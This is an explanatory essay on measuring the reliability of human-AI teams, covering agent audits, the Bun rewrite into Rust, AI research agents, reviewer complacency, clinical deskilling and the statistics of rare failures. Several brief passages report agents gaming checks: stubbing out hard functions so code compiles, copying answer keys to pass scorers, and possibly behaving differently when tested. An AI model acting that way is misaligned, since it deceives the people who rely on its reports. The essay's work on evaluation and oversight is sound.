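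The missing mistakes may also differ from the recorded ones. An agent can check a folder name against the files on disk, but it may be unable to tell that the scientist has chosen a poor question or misread a pattern. This could be part of why the scientist's recorded mistakes look like slips. The record also omits corrections that an agent makes before it sends a message, so it probably overstates the share of corrections that involved several participants.

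The labelling adds some uncertainty, though less than the missing mistakes do. Two human annotators and two OpenAI models checked parts of it. One annotator accepted 18 of 21 correction chains in full, and the OpenAI models accepted 84% and 79% of all 392. When Luthra and colleagues kept only the chains that both models accepted, the share involving several participants hardly changed. Decisions were harder to trace, and the same annotator accepted only eight of 13 decision chains. The annotators may have been two of the paper's authors, because their initials match.

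However, these checks started from chains that Claude had already found. They tested whether the recorded corrections were real, but not how many mistakes the team and the labelling model had both missed. This is somewhat worrying because the agents ran on an earlier Claude model, and related models tend to share errors.

To close the gap, somebody has to compare the work with a standard that doesn't depend on the team. At Brookhaven, silver behenate, a reference material with a known structure, provided that standard for part of the work. An agent used measurements of it to show that the scientist had given an inaccurate figure for the distance between sample and detector.

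For everything else, an expert who had not seen the conversation could take a random sample of decisions and redo the analysis from the raw data. Suppose the expert checked 200 of the 1,633 decisions counted in the audit and judged 15 wrong, of which the team had corrected nine. The estimated catch rate would be 60%, and the six uncorrected mistakes would imply about 49 in the whole project. The estimate would be rough because it would be based on so few mistakes, but the existing record doesn't provide one.

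The sample should include choices that nobody discussed. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitoring programs can find important choices that an agent made during a long run without showing them to the user, and whether the programs can point to the evidence. A record of messages alone would miss these choices, which is a good reason to keep file changes and tool calls too.

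Luthra and colleagues acknowledge that even a complete audit of Brookhaven would describe only one scientist, one instrument and one set of agents. The audit's main value for other teams is its method.

### A project with a ready-made test

Some projects come with an independent standard. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, and until 2026 its developers wrote most of it in the language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved it to Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors, by running about 50 agent workflows over 11 days. The original had 535,496 lines of code. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once under one engineer.

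In most workflows, one agent wrote or repaired code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied their suggestions. The reviewers saw the proposed change without the first agent's reasoning. Sumner spent most of his time reading the output and changing the workflows when something went wrong. For instance, when he asked for code that compiled, agents began replacing difficult functions with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

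Sumner could judge progress because Bun already had a test suite that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. On one Linux system, the suite made 1.39 million checks. When the new version first ran on the company's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. He merged the code once every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

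Users and developers still found 19 regressions, which are things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Rust removed a line from the finished program, while Zig would have kept it. The line still ran in the debugging version, so that version worked. A reviewer comparing the two programs line by line would have trouble noticing such a mistake, and a second reviewer of the same kind may miss it for the same reason.

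Nineteen regressions in about a million new lines is a good result, and all of them have been fixed. But the count again includes only mistakes that somebody noticed, and Sumner published it before the full release. He also works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. Willison (2026), a software developer, provides some outside support for Sumner's claim that the new version is in real use. He found its version number in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

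### Research without a ready-made test

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents work that no program could grade. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its running costs and further money for experiments to write a paper on each question. The original authors then reviewed the results.

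The researchers rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. The agents had done all the engineering and run hundreds of experiments, but they drew broad conclusions from small tests and gave up promising ideas too early. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both finished with more than half of their running budget unspent.

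The agents received plenty of criticism. Another agent reviewed the drafts over about 15 rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside AI reviewer. By comparison, a failing test in the Bun project identified a particular behaviour that had to change, and it kept failing until somebody changed that behaviour.

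Kirgis and colleagues point out that these reviews can't show that the AI reviewer could recognise good research, because both papers were bad. Mixing in the original authors' papers would have helped settle this.

The agents' logs also contain successful corrections. One agent repaired a group of crashing servers and later found an error in its own statistics that had seemed to reverse its main result. This project might have scored well in an audit that counted corrections. Evaluators therefore need to judge the final result as well as record the team's repairs, or they will miss cases where a team carefully carries out a poor plan.

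Only Bun had tests, but other differences could also explain why it succeeded and the research failed. Sumner used a newer model and intervened throughout, whereas Kirgis and colleagues deliberately limited human help to matters such as a software fault, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. The research sample is also tiny, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced similar failures, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one model.

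A hospital moving to a new records system can use a program to check whether every old record has a counterpart, but it needs experts to judge whether the staff chose a sensible way to store conflicting diagnoses. If the project's log marks which decisions had an external check, the hospital can report those separately and have its experts review the rest.

Measuring is also safer than asking knowledgeable people what they expect. Before the research runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to make predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. They were wrong, although most correctly expected the papers to fail.

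### Why a reliability figure ages

Suppose the hospital has audited its team properly and found that 1.2% of decisions are wrong after review. That figure will go out of date as the team's people and agents change.

Changes in the agents and the reviewer may hide one another. Suppose the agents get 2% of decisions wrong and the reviewer catches 40% of those mistakes, leaving 1.2% of decisions wrong. Six months later, better agents get only 1% wrong, but the reviewer has come to trust them and catches 10% of their mistakes. Only 0.9% of decisions are now wrong, so the team appears to have improved. If the work then becomes harder and the agents' mistake rate returns to 2%, the share of wrong decisions rises to 1.8%. In a project that fails if any of its 100 decisions is wrong, the chance of success would fall from 40% to 16%. It would be 30% if the reviewer still caught 40% of mistakes.

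People review less for several reasons. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI describe adjusting their effort to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the system. Some checked less on purpose, to save their attention for other work, while others noticed only later that they had stopped checking. One said that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". No single behaviour reliably separated good oversight from bad, so a hospital can't infer a catch rate from how long its staff look at the screen.

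People also get into the habit of relying on signs that used to be good enough. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time, but they could become less accurate after a change of model without the developer noticing.

A new model can make a team less reliable even if it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the old agents mishandle addresses in 2% of records, and the reviewer, who knows this weakness, catches 80% of the mistakes. That leaves mistakes in 0.4% of records. The new agents handle addresses perfectly but get allergies wrong in 1% of records, and the reviewer catches only 10% of these mistakes because she isn't looking for them. That leaves mistakes in 0.9% of records, more than double the earlier rate.

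Brookhaven provides a small real example of a change in configuration without a change of model. In the second session, the lead agent could hold only a fifth as much text in its context, and its software had to compress its history 21 times, compared with once or twice in each of the other sessions. The specialist agents caught 59% of the lead agent's recorded mistakes in that session, compared with 30% in the first and 25% in the third. The scientist caught only 5%, compared with 23% and 17%. Luthra and colleagues suggest that the smaller context may explain the pattern. The experiments also differed between sessions, so the cause is uncertain, but the example shows how changing a setting could affect who finds the mistakes even when the model stays the same.

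There is little direct evidence on people who supervise AI for months. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research in the field as conceptual or based on controlled, mostly artificial checking tasks. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) lists developers' reliance on agents and their ability to keep their own skills among the topics future studies could examine.

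One exception is Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. They followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months, and changed the tutors' software partway through based on what they had learned, with mixed success. The study covers what the work is like and which parts a better display can improve, so it can guide the design of a supervisor's job, but it doesn't measure whether supervisors catch fewer mistakes over time. The code-review study by He and colleagues covers a longer period, but it describes how much people reviewed, not how well.

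### Skill after exposure to AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

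*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

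This observational study looked back at existing records and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so the fall could have other causes. The review mentions seasonal variation, other trends over time and changes in the mix of patients. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

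The researchers told The Hospitalist that each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the decrease was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. They took this as a sign that even skilled doctors are affected. Chance would also tend to produce the larger decrease, because a centre with an unusually good three months will usually do less well in the next three.

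The detection rate also doesn't measure what share of adenomas the doctor found, because nobody knows how many patients had one that the doctor missed. A group of healthier patients would lower the rate even if the doctor were just as skilled.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) used a better design for this question. The study followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Each doctor aimed to perform at least 100 procedures in each phase. The outcome was the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

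| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Their detection rate after the AI was removed looks higher than at the start, but the gap nearly disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues found no clear loss or gain of skill in either group.

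That doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but a smaller fall of about three percentage points would be consistent with both studies. The studies also measured different things, and everyone in the Norwegian study went through the phases in the same order, so a trend over time could have hidden a loss.

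Both studies are indirect evidence about people who supervise agents. Spotting a polyp is a visual skill that doctors use many times a day, and nobody knows whether the ability to review an agent's database changes fades faster or more slowly. The Norwegian trial is most useful as a model for a study that would measure this.

### Detecting change in a team

To keep its reliability figure current, a hospital can regularly plant mistakes in ordinary work, have its staff do some cases without AI, and rerun its agents on a fixed set of tasks. Each measurement responds to a different kind of change, provided that the difficulty of the test cases stays the same.

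| What has changed | Catch rate for seeded mistakes | People's accuracy without AI | Agents' success on fixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have lost skill | Falls | Falls | Same |
| People review less carefully | Falls | Same | Same |
| The new model makes more mistakes | Same | Same | Falls |
| The hospital's work has become harder | Same | Same | Same |

Hospital staff may catch fewer planted mistakes because they have lost skill, because they are reviewing less carefully, or both. If planting mistakes were the hospital's only test, it couldn't tell whether staff needed training or a lighter workload.

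Reviewers will remember planted errors they have seen, so each round needs new ones. The simplest way to keep the rounds comparable is to prepare a large pool of errors before the project begins and draw from it at random. After a model update, the hospital should keep drawing from the old pool to see whether its reviewers have changed. It should also add mistakes that the new model tends to make, because the old pool alone would only show how well staff catch errors that the agents no longer make.

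Periods without AI should fall on randomly chosen days. If managers choose quiet days, reviewers may do well because they have more time. The Norwegian design would also be stronger if different people went without AI in different months, so that a busy season or a new type of record didn't affect everyone's results at the same stage. Working without AI might slow the loss of skill that these periods are meant to measure, which would benefit the hospital but complicate the comparison with teams that never switch the AI off.

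Some workflows let a hospital measure people's unaided accuracy during normal work. In the confirmation tree, as Berger and colleagues note, people judge cases without being influenced by the AI. If experts later check a sample of those first judgments each month, the hospital can track unaided accuracy without setting aside separate days.

The fixed tasks are for testing a model update before it reaches real records. Both the old and the new version should attempt every task several times, and the results should be compared task by task. Suppose the old version usually succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks and the new one on 93. The totals show only a gain of three tasks, even if five of the new version's seven failures are on tasks the old one handled well. Staff would need to know which five, because they have learned to trust the model on those tasks.

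The tasks should stay private, for the same reason that Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished papers. Some should end with a human review, since testing agents alone can't show how reviewers will respond to a new kind of mistake. The set will slowly stop resembling the hospital's work. As the last row of the table suggests, all three measurements can hold steady while the team does worse on its actual cases, so each round also needs a few recent decisions that an outside expert has checked.

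None of this works if the hospital doesn't know when its agents changed. Luthra and colleagues published the software version, model and context size for each session, but the first session's log omitted the model's reasoning effort setting. Providers can also change a model's behaviour without changing its name, so the fixed tasks are worth rerunning on a schedule as well as after every announced update.

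## How many runs a claim of dependability needs

Regular checks can reveal that a team is getting worse, but showing that it was dependable to begin with takes many more runs. Suppose the invented team now moves records for one hospital after another, and its manager wants to claim that at most 1% of its projects fail. To support that claim with 95% confidence, the team has to complete 299 projects without a failure. If each project takes 50 hours, that is about 15,000 hours of work, or more than eight years for one team.

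### Counting projects without a failure

If projects fail independently with probability p, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1%, this chance drops just below 5% at 299 projects. A team that fails more often than that would therefore have less than a 5% chance of such a record, which is what 95% confidence means here. (It doesn't mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true.)

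Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, derives a shortcut. Set the chance of a perfect record to 5% and take logarithms:

n ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n runs without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude from 30 operations without a complication that a technique is safe, when its complication rate could still be almost 10%.

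One failure raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the manager would need 473 projects instead of 299. Cook (2023) also gets 4.7/n in *First time seeing a rare event*, as the upper end of a two-sided Bayesian interval.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Projects needed with no failure | With one failure | With two failures | Team hours with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% fail | 29 | 46 | 61 | 1,450 |
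| At most 5% fail | 59 | 93 | 124 | 2,950 |
| At most 1% fail | 299 | 473 | 628 | 14,950 |
| At most 0.1% fail | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 | about 150,000 |

Even a good team can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half of what the manager claims, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 projects without a failure. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. Planning 473 projects and allowing one failure would raise the 74% to 92%, but the manager has to choose this plan before the test starts. If the manager plans 299 projects and extends the test to 473 only after seeing one failure, a team with a failure rate of 1% will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

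Counting decisions instead of projects doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. For a 100-decision project to fail only 1% of the time, each decision can have only about a 0.01% chance of ruining it. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 30,000 decisions without a ruinous mistake, which is again 300 projects. This is the best case, because it assumes the decisions are independent.

### Comparisons and clustered cases

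Suppose a company wants to compare teams with agents working alone, and their true failure rates are 5% and 10%. It uses the conventional 5% significance level and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call the power of the test. The number of independent cases it needs in each arm is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The answer is about 430 cases per arm. Telling a 1% failure rate from a 2% one would take about 2,300, although one rate is still double the other.

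Cases from the same team are not independent. A team with a careless reviewer will do worse than average on all its cases, so its twentieth case provides less new information than its first. Suppose each team handles m cases, and the outcomes of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. If σ² is the variance of one outcome, the variance of the team's total number of failures is

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²

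With independent cases, only the first term would remain. Dividing the whole expression by that term shows how many times more cases the company needs because of clustering:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each team supplies 20 cases and the correlation between cases from the same team is 0.2, the design effect is 4.8. The required sample rises from 430 cases to about 2,060, or about 100 teams, per arm. By comparison, the audit at Brookhaven covered one team.

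Giving each team more cases hardly helps. At this correlation, 20 cases from one team provide as much information as 4.2 independent cases, and 100 provide as much as 4.8. The limit is 1/ρ, or five independent cases, however many the team handles.

A manager who only wants to make a claim about one team doesn't need 100 others, but mistakes also cluster within projects. In the earlier hospital example, the team makes no mistakes at the half of hospitals with tidy records and gets 2% of decisions wrong at the half with messy ones. The correlation between two decisions in the same project is only about 0.01, but over 100 decisions this gives a design effect of 2, so a project provides only as much information about the average mistake rate as 50 independent decisions. The loss is probably larger in real chains, because one wrong field match can lead to several later mistakes.

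Ignoring clustering can make chance look like progress. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when self-driving cars being tested in California left autonomous mode. Waymo's rate per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But the variance of its monthly counts was twice what independent events would produce. Allowing for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, leaving no clear evidence of a decline.

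### Failure rates too low to test

Testing becomes hopeless when failures have to be extremely rare. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer who knows nothing else about it. They assume that its hazard, λ, is constant but unknown. After the test, the observer's belief about λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over that belief gives

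chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If an observer starts in ignorance and sees a system run for some period without failure, the chance that it will run equally long again without failure is one half. Even a billion hours without a failure would give only an even chance of another billion, and 299 perfect projects would give only about an even chance that the next 299 will all be perfect.

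Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long such tests would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years. They make an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in normal use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system normally gets one input a day and can handle ten a second, the single-copy test would take 1.3 years instead of more than a million. This could help in testing agents alone, since they can work in parallel and don't have to wait for the next hospital, but it can't help much in testing the people who check them.

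The best-known version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing with 80% power that the cars were 20% safer than people would take 11 billion miles, which the same fleet would need about 500 years to drive and a larger fleet proportionally less.

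The same calculation requires much less testing for common events. Kalra and Paddock found that 3.9 million miles without an injury, or two months of driving for the same fleet, would be enough to show that its injury rate matches that of human drivers. A 1% failure rate on 50-hour projects is one failure in 5,000 hours, which testing can establish if someone pays for the runs. To show that at most one project in 10,000 seriously injures a patient, however, the invented team would need 30,000 projects without such an injury, or 1.5 million hours.

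### Multiplying separately measured rates

The main way round these numbers is to divide a failure into parts that happen more often. Suppose a hospital project fails only if the team makes a mistake, the reviewer misses it and nobody can reverse it. The team gets 1% of decisions wrong, the reviewer misses 20% of mistakes and 5% of mistakes are irreversible. If these things are unrelated, the average number of irreversible mistakes that get through in a project is

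100 × 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01

so about 1% of projects fail.

Each part is much easier to measure than the failure itself. The manager might find 50 mistakes in 50 projects, then plant 200 mistakes and see the reviewer miss 40. Experts might examine 200 past mistakes and judge ten irreversible. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimated failure rate of 1% per project, which is uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction if the observations are independent. Reaching the same precision by counting failed projects would take about 740 projects. If the manager had only the 50 projects and none failed, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 6% on the failure rate.

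Multiplying the upper bounds of the three parts gives too high an upper bound for their product. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining bounds from the rule of three compounds their pessimism. Here, multiplying the three separate 95% bounds gives 2.6%, while a 95% bound calculated for the product is about 1.8%.

A more serious error arises if the parts depend on one another. Of every 100 mistakes in the example, 20 go unnoticed and five are irreversible. The multiplication assumes that, on average, one mistake is both. But a deleted record leaves nothing for the reviewer to look at, so she may miss four of the five irreversible mistakes. About 4% of projects would then fail. If she examines every deletion closely and misses none, no project fails this way. The three rates are the same in both cases, so they only narrow this failure rate to between 0% and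 5%.

Software engineers met this problem when they tried to build reliable systems from several versions of a program that vote on each result. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A one-year test would probably contain no joint failure. As Butler and Finelli point out, engineers who concluded from this that the versions fail independently would calculate a rate of three joint failures in 100 million hours, more than 300 times too low.

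Experiments on less reliable programs have found such dependence. Butler and Finelli describe a study by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest one reason is that some inputs are hard for every version. Hard cases and shared causes likewise make a team's checks fail together. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying the reliabilities of an AI system's components unless there is evidence that the components fail independently under the same conditions.

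The manager can remove part of the problem by planting only irreversible mistakes in a copy of the records and measuring how many the reviewer misses. A hundred planted mistakes would easily distinguish a reviewer who misses 20% from one who misses 80%. The project's failure rate then depends on how often the team makes irreversible mistakes and how often the reviewer misses them. These two rates can still be related, because confusing records may both cause more mistakes and make them harder to notice. The manager therefore has to plant the mistakes in the kind of records where the team tends to make them.

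### What else weakens a count

A perfect record supports a claim only about the conditions that produced it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that valid testing is very demanding even for a failure rate of one in 1,000. The tester has to draw cases at random from the real pattern of use, reproduce the real environment and judge every result correctly. Suppose a tenth of hospitals have old records that exist only as scans, and the manager's 299 projects include none of these hospitals. The team could fail at every one of them, and its overall failure rate would then be at least 10% despite the perfect record.

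Agents may also behave differently during tests. An agent that recognises a rehearsal might take more care than it does in real work, or satisfy the scoring program without doing the task properly. More rehearsals wouldn't reveal either problem. Test conditions can also make agents look worse than they would be in use. Pan and colleagues mention cyber evaluations in which agents affected real systems while their ordinary safeguards were reduced or switched off. To find out how well rehearsals predict real work, the manager has to compare them with real projects that experts check afterwards.

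A count of failures gives each one equal weight, although a few may cause most of the harm. Suppose 1% of projects fail in an ordinary way that costs $100,000, and another 0.1% end in a disaster that costs $10 million. The average cost per project is $1,000 from ordinary failures and $10,000 from disasters. Yet there is a 74% chance that a series of 299 projects includes no disaster, so the manager would probably see only ordinary failures and miss most of the average cost.

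The team also has to stay the same until all 299 projects are finished. Ten identical teams working in parallel would still need about ten months, and the provider might replace the model before then. Pan and colleagues consider evidence out of date once the model, its tools or the documents it draws on change. If the model changes after 150 successful projects and the remaining 149 also succeed, the new model's record supports an upper bound of only 2% on its failure rate.

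### Growth models, earlier evidence and accelerated tests

Reliability engineers have long had to work with little failure data, and Pan and colleagues argue that most of the engineers' methods can be adapted to AI. These methods reduce the number of runs needed by adding assumptions, which also need evidence.

A reliability growth model estimates how the failure rate falls as engineers repair the faults that testing reveals. With such a model, the manager could learn from failures in early projects instead of restarting the count after each repair. Progress usually slows because the most frequent faults appear first and later repairs remove rarer ones. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time to the next failure nearly quadrupled between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

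Most growth models also assume that repairs are perfect or that bad ones average out over time, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can do unlimited damage. Pan and colleagues count retraining a model or tightening its permissions as a repair. That is reasonable for permissions, which usually affect a known set of actions. But a retrained model may behave differently on every task, so the old model's failures may be a poor guide to the new model's reliability.

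In the California data, reliability growth was clearer for some other companies than for Waymo. Cruise's cars left autonomous mode about 7% less often per mile each month, and Pony AI's about 14% less often, even after Pan and colleagues allowed for uneven counts. However, leaving autonomous mode isn't a crash, and a car can behave dangerously while staying in that mode.

Bayesian methods let the manager start from earlier evidence. A simple way is to give old projects less weight than new ones. If the team completed 200 perfect projects with its previous model, and the manager counts each as half a project, 199 more would bring the total to 299. But someone has to justify that weight. If the old projects are irrelevant, the 199 new ones support only a 1.5% bound on the failure rate.

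A record of successful updates doesn't justify much confidence either. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an observer knew nothing about a method beforehand and has seen it succeed n times out of n, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After nine model updates that all kept the team within its target, the chance that the tenth will too is 10/11, or 91%.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a more powerful method for conventional software. If engineers have examined a program's design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, n hours without failure make another 10n such hours likely. The engineers can then test for 10,000 hours, approve the program for its first 100,000 hours of use, and use that experience to approve the next period. The initial confidence must come from understanding how the program works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for current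 AI, so they prefer to surround it with simpler components that engineers can check in this way. A hospital might apply the method to the program that blocks unauthorised deletions, but not to the agents that request them.

Accelerated tests use difficult conditions to make failures appear sooner. Pan and colleagues distinguish between running more tasks in the same time, feeding the system harder or corrupted inputs, and disturbing its environment, for instance by making tools fail. Such tests can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose a tenth of hospitals have messy records and the team fails only there. To show that at most 1% of all projects fail, the manager has to show that at most 10% fail at the hospitals with messy records. That takes 29 projects there without a failure, instead of 299 across all hospitals.

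That works only if tidy records are safe and the share of messy ones is known. If the team also failed on 1% of tidy records, the same 29 projects would be compatible with an overall failure rate of 1.9%. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that stress tests can measure software's reliability, because software often fails on an unusual combination of events rather than under more of a known stress. They see such tests mainly as a way to find faults. Checking the assumed link between difficult and ordinary conditions requires records from real use, including how much work the agents did and how often they failed. Pan and colleagues report that no public collection of such records exists for agents.

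## Designing a measurement programme

Nobody can run enough projects to count rare failures, so the manager of the invented hospital team has to combine several kinds of evidence. The programme could have five stages, from cheap tests of the agents to limited use on real records. If an early stage gives a bad result, the manager can stop before paying for the later ones. The costs in the table are rough estimates for this team.

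| Stage | Question | Rough cost | Result that would count against the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tasks cut to several lengths | Do agents become less reliable as a run goes on? | 1,200 agent runs, 480 expert hours | Success falls faster with length than a constant hazard predicts |
| 2. Planted mistakes | How often does the team repair mistakes, and how far do they spread? | 300 agent runs, 200 reviewer hours | The team rarely repairs old mistakes, or each mistake causes more than one other |
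| 3. Random assignment | Does this way of working beat the alternatives? | 3,200 team hours | People alone or agents alone make fewer grave mistakes |
| 4. Parallel running | Do the results hold on current work? | 500 team hours, 35 expert hours | The team makes more mistakes than the existing process |
| 5. Limited real use | What harm does the team do in practice? | Five expert hours per project | Any irreversible harm, or more mistakes than in the tests |

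The manager has to fix the exact thresholds before each stage starts, because a manager who chose them after seeing the results could pass almost any team. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which lists research needs for the Air Force, distinguishes between measures and metrics. A measure is a scale, such as the share of mistakes that the team repairs, and a metric is the level on that scale that counts as good enough.

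### Tasks cut to several lengths

METR's data can't show whether an agent's hazard rises during a task. To test this, Zhao suggests running nested versions of the same task, in which each shorter version is the opening part of the longer ones. The manager could take 60 stretches of 80 decisions from earlier migrations and make four versions of each, covering the first 10, the first 20, the first 40 and all 80 decisions. Running every version five times would make 1,200 runs.

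At $20 a run, the agents would cost $24,000. The answer key would cost twice as much, because experts have to establish the right answer to all 4,800 decisions. At six minutes per decision and $100 an hour, that would take 480 hours and cost $48,000.

If the hazard is constant, one run of 40 decisions is as risky as two separate runs of the first 20, however much the tasks differ in difficulty:

share of 40-decision runs that succeed = pass^2 for the 20-decision versions

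If pass^2 at 20 decisions is 68% but only 50% of the 40-decision runs succeed, the second half of these tasks is riskier than the first. If 75% succeed, the second half is safer. With 60 tasks, the comparison would be accurate to within roughly eight percentage points. It assumes that runs are independent, but unlike Zhao's reanalysis of METR's data, it doesn't assume a particular curve or that short and long tasks vary equally in difficulty.

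The second half may be riskier only because its decisions are harder. To find out, the manager can give a fresh agent a correct set of records at decision 20 and let it make the next 20 decisions, which takes another 300 runs. If the fresh agent fails as often as agents that reached decision 20 themselves, the later decisions are harder. If it fails less often, something about working through the first 20 decisions makes agents less reliable.

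Some shortcuts that look harmless would bias the result. In Zhao's simulations, leaving out tasks solved by every model or by none made a rising hazard harder to see, so the manager should keep such tasks. She should also fix the number of runs in advance and spread each task's runs over several days, so that one server fault can't spoil them all.

A measurement programme also needs a rule for cheating, because an agent can pass an automated scorer by copying the answer key without doing the task. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its own suite of software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

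This stage tests only the agents. A team whose agents do badly on 80 decisions may still do well if somebody catches their mistakes.

### Planted mistakes

Evaluators can use the same tasks to study what happens after a mistake. In 300 further runs of the 40-decision versions, software replaces the agent's tenth decision with a plausible wrong one. The earlier runs of these versions serve as the comparison group, as long as the model hasn't changed since.

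Suppose that by decision 40 the altered runs contain an average of 1.9 mistakes besides the planted one, and the unaltered runs contain 0.4. Each planted mistake has then caused 1.5 more on average. Zhao points out that planting errors in nested tasks could distinguish between differences in difficulty, agents misled by their own errors, and failure to recover, which look alike in ordinary data.

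People then review 4,000 verified decisions, 200 of which the tester has altered. At three minutes each, this takes 200 hours. Half of the planted mistakes should be irreversible, because the hospital most needs to know how often its reviewers miss those.

The measured catch rate will probably be too high, because one decision in 20 is wrong in this test, compared with one in 100 in the hypothetical team's usual work. The planted mistakes are also limited to kinds that somebody has already thought of.

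### Random assignment to ways of working

The manager can now choose a few arrangements to compare with people alone and agents alone. In one, an agent proposes and a person approves. Another could be the confirmation tree, in which a second person decides whenever the first person and the AI disagree. A third could give people only the decisions the agents are unsure about.

Evaluators should assign staff to working arrangements at random. If staff chose for themselves, the most careful people might all prefer the same arrangement and make it look better than it is.

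This is the most expensive stage because each group has to carry out whole chains. Distinguishing a 20% failure rate from a 40% one takes about 80 independent chains per group. If a chain has 20 decisions and takes ten hours, the four groups that include people need 3,200 hours, or nearly two years of one team's work. Distinguishing 5% from 10% would take more than five times as long. A single hospital is unlikely to pay for that, but several could share the cost, since the ranking of the arrangements may carry over between hospitals better than any one mistake rate.

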